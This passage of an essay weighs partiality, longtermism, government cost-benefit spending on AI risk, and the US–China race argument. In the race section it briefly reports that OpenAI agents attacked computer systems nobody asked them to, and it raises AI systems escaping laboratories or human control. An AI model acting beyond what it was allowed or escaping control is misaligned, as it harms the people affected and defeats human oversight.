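For about four centuries, the kinship discount reduces people's weight more than the constant rate does. After that, the kinship discount hardly increases, and most of the people in the longtermist's calculation live later still. The smallest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill cite is 10^14 future people. If each has 1/500 of the weight of a person alive today, together they have the weight of 200 billion people alive today, or 25 times the present population. So somebody who discounts for kinship, but still thinks it good for future people to exist, ends up close to the longtermists' view. Mogensen accepts that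 even with the discount, people today may have to make very great sacrifices for the future.

The halving also needn't reduce a person's total concern for later generations of her own family. A woman with two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren gives each child a weight of about 1/2, each grandchild 1/4 and each great-grandchild 1/8, so each generation as a whole matters about equally to her. The total special concern for one future person stays constant too, because a child has two parents who each give her half, and a great-grandchild has eight great-grandparents who each give her an eighth. If the world's special concern for future people were just the sum of its members' concern, it wouldn't decline at all. Mogensen would need some other account of how individuals' reasons combine, and he leaves that question to future research.

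He also distinguishes the discount that morality requires from the larger one it permits. A parent may buy her child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one and give the difference to children in extreme poverty. By the same reasoning, a mother is probably free to give her remote descendants nearly as much weight as her grandchildren.

### Is nearness in time enough?

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks that nearness in time by itself strengthens the duty to save people, whether or not they are related to us. He imagines a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can disable only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

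Lloyd's explanation is that people who live at about the same time share a moral burden. Next week, the people in the first town will be able to influence almost all the events that the woman can influence now. By the time the second missile is due, seventy years of those events will be in the past, and nobody in the second town will be able to influence them. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events creates a special obligation, as friendship does. He thinks this discount must also level off, because otherwise there would be some date so remote that saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people then.

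Public opinion partly supports him. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324. The halving in the table would require about 990, which is a much steeper discount.

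In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing burdens gives people special obligations to one another in this way. In their example, George and his ex-wife Jane are now strangers but still share duties to their children. If a fire traps Jane and their daughter Judy, George should obviously save Judy. Lloyd avoids implying that George should favour Jane by counting the burdens people could share instead of the ones they do. Beard and Kaczmarek respond that people alive today could have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty of reparation. They find it absurd that we should owe one another more because we might have been partners in crime.

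They offer a better reason for favouring the present. In a hypothetical mining disaster, injured miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a one-way tunnel from A to B. Rescuers in A can reach both groups, but rescuers in B can reach only the miners in B. If the rescuers all cared equally about every miner, those in B would get more help, so rescuers in A should give priority to the miners in A. Similarly, only people alive now can help people alive now, while people in the future can also get help from one another.

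This is a good reason to leave many future problems to future people, but not extinction, since they can't help themselves if they never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that discounting weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly. Lloyd is less sure, because so much depends on the level at which the discount stops. He calculates that $3,500 could save one life with bednets or, on the most favourable estimate, add 500 future lives by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. If very distant people count for less than about 1/500, the nets are the better choice. Lloyd doesn't do this calculation for AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for AI spending, and the same estimate of 10^14 future people, $1 billion would add a billion lives, or one per dollar. Saving a life with nets costs $4,000, so AI spending would be the better choice unless distant people counted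 for less than 1/4,000.

These sums rest on the assumption that creating a life is as good as saving one, which Lloyd grants only for the sake of argument. Someone who starts from special obligations has little reason to grant it, because a person who never exists has no relationship with anybody. If she grants it, she has accepted one of the main longtermist premises, and her partiality only changes the numbers in the sums.

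### Communities that outlast their members

The political theorist Avner de-Shalit argued in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995) that a community can include people who haven't been born. As Lloyd describes the view, we should favour people nearer to us in time to the extent that they belong to our moral community. Members of a Welsh-speaking chapel may well feel that they belong with the people who will sing there in 2100. They may feel much less connected to whoever lives in the valley in 2600, who may not speak Welsh or believe in God.

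If AI transforms work and belief within a generation, people in 2080 may have very little in common with us, and on de-Shalit's view we would owe them less. It seems perverse to owe people less because we have changed their world so much. The view also doesn't resolve the original difficulty. If the chapel's future members never exist, the present members haven't failed them, so any loss must fall on the present members.

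Samuel Scheffler argues that the end of humanity would be a serious loss. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published in *Death and the Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He expects that much of what you do would come to seem less worth doing if you knew that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after you died, even if you lived a normal lifespan. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political activism and having children among the examples and, more provocatively, music, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex.

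Your dismay might just be horror at your children's and friends' violent deaths. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P.D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile. Everyone can live to old age, but nobody will come after them. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people in the novel become listless and depressed, and lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Scheffler's claim that we would react similarly is known as the afterlife conjecture. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, describes it as the claim that many of our values and practices rest on the assumption that humanity will continue.

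In the infertility case, extinction is a loss to people who already exist, and nobody wrongs a future person because there are none. A cancer researcher whose work needed another fifty years to produce a cure loses most of the point of her career. She can regret this without believing that it's good to create happy people or estimating how many there might have been.

Philosophers disagree about how much would lose its value. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose comments appear in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, both thought he had exaggerated. Frankfurt pointed out that people value many things for their own sake, and a pianist could surely still enjoy Schubert. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in *Boston Review*, finds the demoralisation understandable and distinct from distress about one's own death.

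Scheffler also draws a stronger conclusion, that the existence of future strangers matters more to us in some ways than our own survival. His reason is that we mostly carry on cheerfully even though everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, whereas universal infertility would devastate us. The philosopher Hiller calls this reasoning fallacious. It is open to doubt, because people have always known that they will die and have planned their lives around it, while infertility would come as a shock. Similarly, a man who is calm about retiring but distraught when he loses his job at 40 doesn't necessarily care more about the job than about what he will lose when he retires.

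Applied to AI, the argument gives a reason to people whom the earlier arguments mostly missed. An 80-year-old grandmother may well die before any catastrophe, and a childless man has no descendants to protect. But if she has taught the violin for forty years and he has spent his life cataloguing moths, both have reason to hope that people will still be playing the violin and studying moths in 2100. Human extinction would end both pursuits whether or not these two foresaw it, so avoiding news about AI might spare them some gloom but wouldn't protect what they care about.

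However, these reasons don't grow in proportion to the size of the future. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Developing a vaccine is worthwhile if there are patients to benefit from it for a few generations, and most traditions would seem to have lasted long enough if they survived another 5,000 years. Someone who worries about extinction for Scheffler's reasons has strong reason to care whether humanity survives this century, but not much reason to care whether it then lasts for a million years or a billion.

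It is also doubtful that these reasons are duties. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler describes reasons of interest (our stake in our own projects), love (of humanity), valuation (our wish for valuable things to last) and reciprocity (the way we and our successors depend on each other). In a review of the book, Greaves reports Scheffler's complaint that utilitarians make all our reasons for caring about the future look like moral duties. Most of the reasons he describes are not. A novelist who stops caring whether anyone will read her after 2050 may be misjudging what her work is worth, but she isn't wronging anyone.

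Traditions come closer to creating duties. The MIT handout mentions Scheffler's idea that taking part in a tradition lets people see themselves as custodians of its values. A museum trustee really is a custodian, having promised to look after the collection for future generations. Beard and Kaczmarek similarly think that people have special moral reasons when they work together on projects so large that they take several generations. It is harder to say that everyone who inherits a language or a religion thereby takes on a duty to keep it going. Even a trustee with such a duty, like a parent, can usually do little about extinction.

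### Partiality to humanity

Scheffler's list includes love of humanity, but it isn't obvious what being partial to humanity would involve. A mother who is partial to her son favours him over other children. If an engineered virus threatens everyone, a person loyal to humanity has nobody to favour over anybody else. They could add up the interests of all human beings, counting each person equally, but that would be impartial aggregation that excludes animals.

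Her loyalty would add something if she cared about humanity as a continuing whole, as a supporter cares about a football club that will outlast all its current players. She would then agree with Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Longtermists usually explain this by the number of future lives at stake. Someone loyal to humanity can instead explain it by the fact that the human race survives the smaller war and can be rebuilt.

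It isn't clear what has to survive for this loyalty to be satisfied. Scheffler writes that what matters to us is that the chain of generations continues, with later people connected to us by familiar causal links. Crocker (2021) thinks that we would and should care about later people for the same reasons even if the links were very unfamiliar. If everyone died and a machine later raised children from frozen embryos, the children could still learn the violin and finish the catalogue of moths. On Crocker's view, that might preserve a good deal of what we care about.

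Loyalty to humanity also gives us a further reason to protect human interests when they conflict with those of other beings. Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. Critics of the way humans treat animals say that favouring our own species is a bias like racism. Williams thought that we matter to ourselves and have no reason to apologise for it. He didn't claim that we matter most from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists seldom treat a person's colour as a reason in its own right, and usually back it up with false claims about intelligence or character. But Williams thought that "he's a human being" is a complete reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and doesn't depend on any false claims.

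Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study our history and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that a human who agreed and offered to help them would be something like a wartime collaborator, and that the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, replied that people have asked this in every war and racial conflict to stop their own side from having doubts. Williams's point about false claims answers only part of Singer's objection, because it rebuts a racist who lies about biology but not a nationalist who truthfully says "they're my people".

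Robert Nozick suggested that the members of any species may give extra weight to their own kind. This makes a preference for humans less arbitrary, since we would have to allow aliens to do the same. But then each side may fight for itself, and we can't use loyalty to decide which ought to win.

Species membership is also a much weaker tie than family. Mogensen considers whether people who live through the same period of history owe each other something, as soldiers who fought in the same war might, and concludes that any such bond must be very weak. So on the relationships view of partiality, we can't have strong special obligations to humanity. On the projects view, such obligations are possible, but only for the few people who have made humanity's survival central to their lives.

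We can object to most AI catastrophes without settling whether Williams was right. His aliens are a hard case because they are wise and good and might be correct about us. An impartial person would object to a virus that kills humans just as strongly as someone with a prejudice in favour of humans. Loyalty to humanity mainly gives people a further reason to care whether anyone survives, regardless of who. An American who cares about the human race as a whole can take real comfort in knowing that Indonesians would survive a disaster and carry on, but one who is loyal to America would take much less comfort in it.

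## What a government owes its citizens, in lives and money

A loyal American can do very little alone to protect other Americans from an AI catastrophe, but her government can spend billions of dollars on safety research, regulate companies, and tax everyone so that nobody leaves the cost to others. Several writers have tried to estimate how much it should spend if it counts only the benefits to Americans. The first question, though, is why a government may favour its own citizens at all.

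### Why a state may favour its own

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) takes the sceptical view that special duties are only general duties shared out for efficiency, and applies it to countries. On this "assigned responsibility" model, borders determine which state protects whom, much as a hospital gives each patient one doctor instead of a small slice of every doctor's time. The US government looks after Americans because they are assigned to it. But if a state can't or won't protect its people, other states become responsible for them, just as any doctor must treat a patient whom a clerk forgot to assign. Goodin concludes that, as things are, putting compatriots first is often wrong. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan objects, like other critics of the sceptical view, that parents wouldn't accept this account of their own duties. Officials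 might well accept it, since their responsibilities come with the job.

The political theorist David Miller thinks that nationality itself creates duties. He holds that members of a group have special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself and not inherently unjust, and if the duties are integral to the relationships within it. He argues that nations meet these conditions, although they must also respect duties of global justice. Critics object that people are born into a nation by luck. Miller answered one of them, Nils Holtug, in a piece that appears online as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*. He says there that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" assumes what the critics need to prove. The comparison with race is harder to answer. Most people think it wrong to favour one's own race, however strongly its members identify with each other, and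 McMahan places nationality somewhere between race and family. McMahan also notes that people disagree about whether the United States is one nation or several, but its government surely has to protect all its citizens from an engineered virus either way.

Officials also control money and power on other people's behalf, like the trustees of a pension fund. Trustees may not give the fund to a worthier cause, even if they feel no affection for the pensioners. Similarly, a president may donate her own savings to a foreign charity, but she may not give away the federal budget or spend it on a bunker for her children. However, this account assumes that we already know who the beneficiaries are and that the money is rightfully theirs. Goodin argues that if some states have too few resources for the people assigned to them, the world should redistribute those resources. A trustee who learns that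 part of the fund may belong to someone else can't simply keep paying the pensioners.

Even someone who thinks nationality is a weak tie can accept that it matters for protection against mass death. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that family partiality applies in almost every area of life, while national partiality applies only in some, including war. An American has no duty to prefer other Americans as friends, or to save a drowning American stranger before a drowning foreign one. But keeping people alive is a large part of what states are for. If national partiality covers defence against an invading army, it is hard to see why it wouldn't cover defence against an AI catastrophe.

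### The price of a statistical life

US agencies have a method for deciding how much to spend on keeping citizens alive. It suits the idea of the state as trustee because it starts from what people would pay for their own safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use for one expected death averted. American agencies mostly infer this value from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

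Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They want an argument that a democratic government could act on. A government that gave enormous weight to the far future might cut pensions and medical care to reduce extinction risk by a tiny amount, and voters would soon remove it.

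Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. They put this at about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

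The US government could reduce the danger in many ways. It could develop prototype vaccines, monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens, take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and pay for AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley expect a package of such measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They count only the benefit to Americans:

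| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe this decade | 0.1 points |
| Chance that an American dies if one happens (5 billion deaths among 9 billion people) | 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
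| Share of that going to Americans already alive (80%) | $517 billion |

So the package is worth more than it costs even if we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations. Most of the assumptions are cautious. The calculation uses the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, and assumes that the government pays everything at the start and receives all the benefit at the end. With the Department of Transportation's main figure, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

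The result is much closer under a less generous standard, in which researchers put a fixed price on each year of healthy life, as they often do when assessing medical treatments. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley calculate, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite but that nobody has updated for inflation since the mid-1990s, the package would be worth about half as much, which is less than its cost. They think many of the individual measures would still be worth more than they cost.

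The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points matters more than any of these choices, and it is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, which differ wherever we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, and call this a low bar. That would remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk. But under their cautious assumptions, and counting only living Americans, the package needs to cut the risk by about 0.077 points to break even. Someone who thinks 0.05 is more accurate should conclude that it isn't worth the money. Their best guess of 0.5 would remove more than a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect from a decade of vaccines, treaties and research grants.

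### How much of the money is for AI

AI gets about 3% of the package's money, though it accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. The listed costs add up to about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for pandemics, up to $10 billion for nuclear war and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

The pandemic measures would be worth funding even if AI were perfectly safe. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. On those figures, cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. A government could therefore accept the whole package while doubting that the AI part achieves anything.

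The AI part therefore needs its own test. Under the same cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans now alive, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about one in 52,000. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is a one-in-100,000 reduction for each well-spent $1 billion. If every billion did as much good as the first and the benefit came within the decade, $10 billion would lower the chance by one in 10,000, about five times the reduction needed. That leaves a fair margin for waste, though both estimated reductions depend on somebody's judgment about what safety research can do.

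### When to stop spending

A government that accepts the first $10 billion still has to decide how much more to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats this as a choice between enjoying income now and being more likely to survive. Jones got the idea from the lockdowns of 2020, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

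In the model, one selfish person stands for all Americans. Out of her income y she spends x on making AI safer and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V, which she discounts by a factor β because it comes later. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

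where u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption. She should go on spending until another dollar of consumption would be worth exactly as much to her as the safety that the dollar buys. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income she spends on safety gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is the danger that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is what her remaining years are worth to her, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, that is about 180 years. If any of the three is close to zero, she should spend almost nothing. Jones uses deliberately low guesses, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 =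 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

The fuller version also assumes that the starting risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it can't be removed at any price, and that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the rest. Under these baseline assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

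Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times, with the starting risk between 0% and 2% and most of the other assumptions varying widely. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

All these figures leave out future generations. When Jones adds one generation as large as the present population, the baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. The total value at stake triples, because each member of the new generation has a whole lifetime ahead and so counts for twice as much as the average living American, who is about 40 and has lived half of one. A citizen who cares about the country's next generation, but not about people in a million years, would therefore want to spend nearly twice as much. Longtermists, by contrast, multiply the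 stakes by thousands or more.

The detailed figures come from a March 2025 working paper. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but now places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, also reports an average of slightly more than 8% and no spending in a third of runs.

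### A problem with the large percentages

The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 times annual GDP, or about $134,000 per American. It would cut each American's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The mistake appears to be in the units. The working paper measures the value of life in years of consumption, but compares it with ten years of spending as though they were one. Counting all ten years of spending has the same effect in the formula as dividing the risk by ten. So spending 15.8% of GDP is right for a 10% risk over the decade, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Under the other baseline assumptions, it is best to spend nothing at a 1% risk, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about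 2.4%. The 8.1% average has the same flaw. With this corrected, counting one future generation matters even more than it first seemed, because it raises the best share at a 1% risk from zero to about 2.7%.

The large percentages therefore apply if the risk is more than 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, but not if it is 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade, as Ord estimates.

A country facing a 1% risk may still have reason to spend money on reducing it, because the baseline is very pessimistic about what money can do. It implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in nine million, some 90 times less than Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. If they are closer to right about the first few billions, that money is well worth spending even for a country that cares only about its own people. A better estimate of the value of life can't settle this disagreement,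 because it is about whether safety research and regulation work.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk for Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) gave a much lower figure, saying it was easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP. At $10 million a life, and counting only American lives, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 34,000. This seems a safer figure for a government to start from than 8% or 16% of GDP.

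### How close this comes to the longtermist's policy

Shulman and Thornley think that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one run by longtermists. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research, are also good ways to save living citizens, so both governments would fund them first. Further measures would then reduce the risk by less. For example, if engineered pathogens posed a 1% risk and either of two measures would halve it, the first one adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

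If Shulman and Thornley are right, a patriot and a longtermist can agree on most of a budget without agreeing about the far future. The main exception is a refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild. It would save hardly any of today's citizens, so it does badly in a national cost-benefit analysis, though it might save humanity. They suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give $5 a year each for the sake of the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This fits the idea of the state as trustee, since pensioners can ask their trustees to give some of the money away.

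### One citizen at a time

Like the loyal citizen's donation, these national calculations add up millions of tiny benefits, and nobody could ever identify whose lives the 181,500 were. Within the country, the method is as impartial as a utilitarian would want, counting a senator's son exactly as much as a stranger in Alaska.

A loyal citizen who ignores foreigners gives up impartiality, which is separate from giving up aggregation. Someone else might care equally about every human being and still refuse to add their claims together, considering only whose individual claim is strongest. The usual reason for refusing is the separateness of persons (nobody experiences the total), and it applies to one country's total as much as to the longtermist's.

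Suppose the government has to justify the whole package to a nurse in Ohio, looking only at what it does for her. Her equal share of the $400 billion is about $1,200, spread over ten years. In return, her risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points. On the cautious figures, this is worth about $1,570 to an average living American, which is more than her share. The same is true for everyone else in her position, so the government can justify the package to each of them without adding up benefits across people.

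A tax that everyone pays also protects a mother's own son far more than her private gift of $100,000 did. It cuts his risk by 0.055 percentage points, about as much as 80 years in a car seat would.

But the package isn't worth the same to every citizen. For a family behind on the rent, $1,200 each may be worth more than the extra safety. The government can deal with that by taxing richer people more. It is harder to justify the package to an 88-year-old man, who will probably die of something else before most of the benefit arrives, unless he cares what happens to his grandchildren.

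A more serious difficulty arises if the money could save a known person instead. Suppose a girl will certainly die without a treatment that costs $10 million. The same money would save four or five Americans on average if the government spent it on the package, so anyone who adds up lives would choose the package. But if the government compares claims one by one, hers is far stronger than that of any citizen who stands to gain 0.055 points. It would have to treat her, and then every patient like her, before it spent anything on preventing catastrophes or even on crash barriers, and hardly anyone thinks governments should work like that.

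A compromise is to add up claims only when people have similar things at stake, so that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. Whether this supports the package depends on how we describe each citizen's stake. She could lose her life, like the girl, but the package changes her chance of dying only slightly. People who think the size of the loss matters most will add up the citizens' claims against the girl's, while people who focus on the small chance won't.

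Someone who refuses to add people's claims together can still support cheap precautions that don't take money from people in desperate need. The AI part of the package would cost each American about $3 a year. If a government left the nurse exposed to a danger it took seriously, saving her $3 would be an odd justification to offer her.

### Sharing the bill

A government that gives no weight to foreigners' lives can still want foreign governments to help pay. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States, so it shouldn't fund the measure alone. But if other countries contribute $400 billion, the United States can pay the remaining $600 billion, which is less than the reduction is worth to it.

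Small countries have even more reason to join in. Denmark has about six million people, so if it values lives as the United States does, the same reduction in risk is worth only about $12 billion to it. That wouldn't justify buying a $400 billion package alone, but it would justify contributing $5 billion to one that wouldn't go ahead without Denmark's help. Neither country has to care about the other's citizens for this to make sense.

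Shulman and Thornley make the same point about replacing fossil fuels, which they think is too expensive to be in any one nation's interest but worthwhile for a coalition. Each member would prefer the others to pay, just as each parent would prefer other parents to pay for a campaign. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested taxing the chips that run AI to pay for safety research, and setting up international agreements and institutions like those that control nuclear weapons.

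Even a government that counts only its own citizens' lives can have reason to pay for safety work abroad. If an AI system that escapes from a foreign laboratory would be as likely to kill Americans as one that escapes in California, the US government should spend its next dollar wherever it most reduces the danger to Americans. That dollar might do more at a foreign laboratory that has taken few precautions than at an American one that has already taken the obvious ones.

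## The argument that loyalty to compatriots requires racing

A government that fears an accident in a foreign laboratory has reason to help make that laboratory safer, but one that is more afraid of how the foreign government would use a working system has reason to build its own first. American officials and AI executives often argue that the United States must stay ahead of China to protect Americans' freedom, health and jobs. A loyal citizen has to take this argument seriously, because it appeals to the same duties that give her government reason to pay for AI safety.

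### The argument for getting there first

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A government must protect its citizens from rival domination, in which another state uses an AI lead to coerce or rule their country.
2. Whichever country leads in advanced AI may be able to dominate the others.
3. A rival is trying to build advanced AI and won't stop if our country does.
4. Nothing else, such as a treaty or better defences, would protect our citizens as well as getting there first.
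5. So the government must get there first, even if hurrying makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

Few people would reject the first premise. Even Goodin's sceptical account of duties to compatriots gives each state the job of protecting its own people. People who make the argument often leave out the fourth premise, but they need it, because a real danger doesn't justify every response to it.

Another version of the argument is based on prosperity. A government should make its citizens healthier and richer, advanced AI could do both, and each year of delay deprives them of a year of better medicine and higher incomes. This would be a reason to hurry even if China stopped developing AI.

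### Could a lead bring domination?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the second premise in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had much better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thought it might be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage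 its missiles before it fired them.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, but asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more robots in its factories. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Military drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews, which a model's higher test score doesn't provide.

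He also accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of assuming that AI will obey its government whenever the subject is China, although Amodei warns elsewhere that it might escape human control. This is a problem for the whole argument, because an AI system that could disarm a nuclear power would be very dangerous if it stopped obeying. People who think a lead would bring domination should therefore usually expect a rushed system to be more dangerous as well.

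The argument also assumes that a rival with the power to dominate other countries would want to use it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei as worrying about China because it is autocratic and runs "a high-tech surveillance state". But a government can treat its own citizens badly without trying to rule anyone else's. Aschenbrenner admitted that he didn't know what China's leaders intended, but he thought it reckless to rely on their restraint, given their camps for Uyghurs, suppression of Hong Kong and claims on Taiwan. A government can have a duty to prepare for an attack that isn't certain, but how much risk it should impose on its citizens in preparing depends on how likely the attack is.

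### Wanting a lead and wanting speed

Some people want their country to be ahead so that it has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner was one of them, though he is known as an advocate of racing. He thought a country with a two-month lead would have no time for safety, whereas one with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical moment and study what it had built. In his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States was going to win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States wouldn't interfere in its affairs. He called a treaty before then "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

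Amodei has moved towards more caution. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, as Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* reports. Häggström read that essay as a call to press on at full speed. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

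But according to Bauschard, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He fears that otherwise Chinese developers will take the risks that American companies are avoiding and, if they survive, be able to dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them.

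Amodei's company, Anthropic, has made the same case to the US government. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, which extends the duty to compatriots from governments to businesses. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the company competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has pointed out (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That is a good reason to check Amodei's argument carefully, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about China.

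Other people want speed itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, modifiable models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and that China is already ahead on free models. Qwen, one of China's free models, had three billion downloads in six months.

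President Trump answered Amodei the day after the September essay came out. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help deal with the risks, and that people were warning about things that wouldn't happen.

This exchange shows that the plan to build a lead and then use it for safety work depends on someone being willing to give up some of that lead. In September 2026 the United States had a lead, and the head of one of its top AI companies was asking to use some of it, but the president treated it as something to protect. Officials can always find a reason to stay a little further ahead, especially if they doubt that the danger is real.

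### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, includes the longer text, which calls victory "imperative" and compares the contest to the space race. Most of the plan's measures are meant to make American AI develop and spread faster, for example by removing regulations and building power stations. But the plan also includes research on how to control and understand AI systems, tests of their dangers, and protection against biological weapons. It makes the argument from prosperity too, promising American workers and their families better-paid jobs and new medicines.

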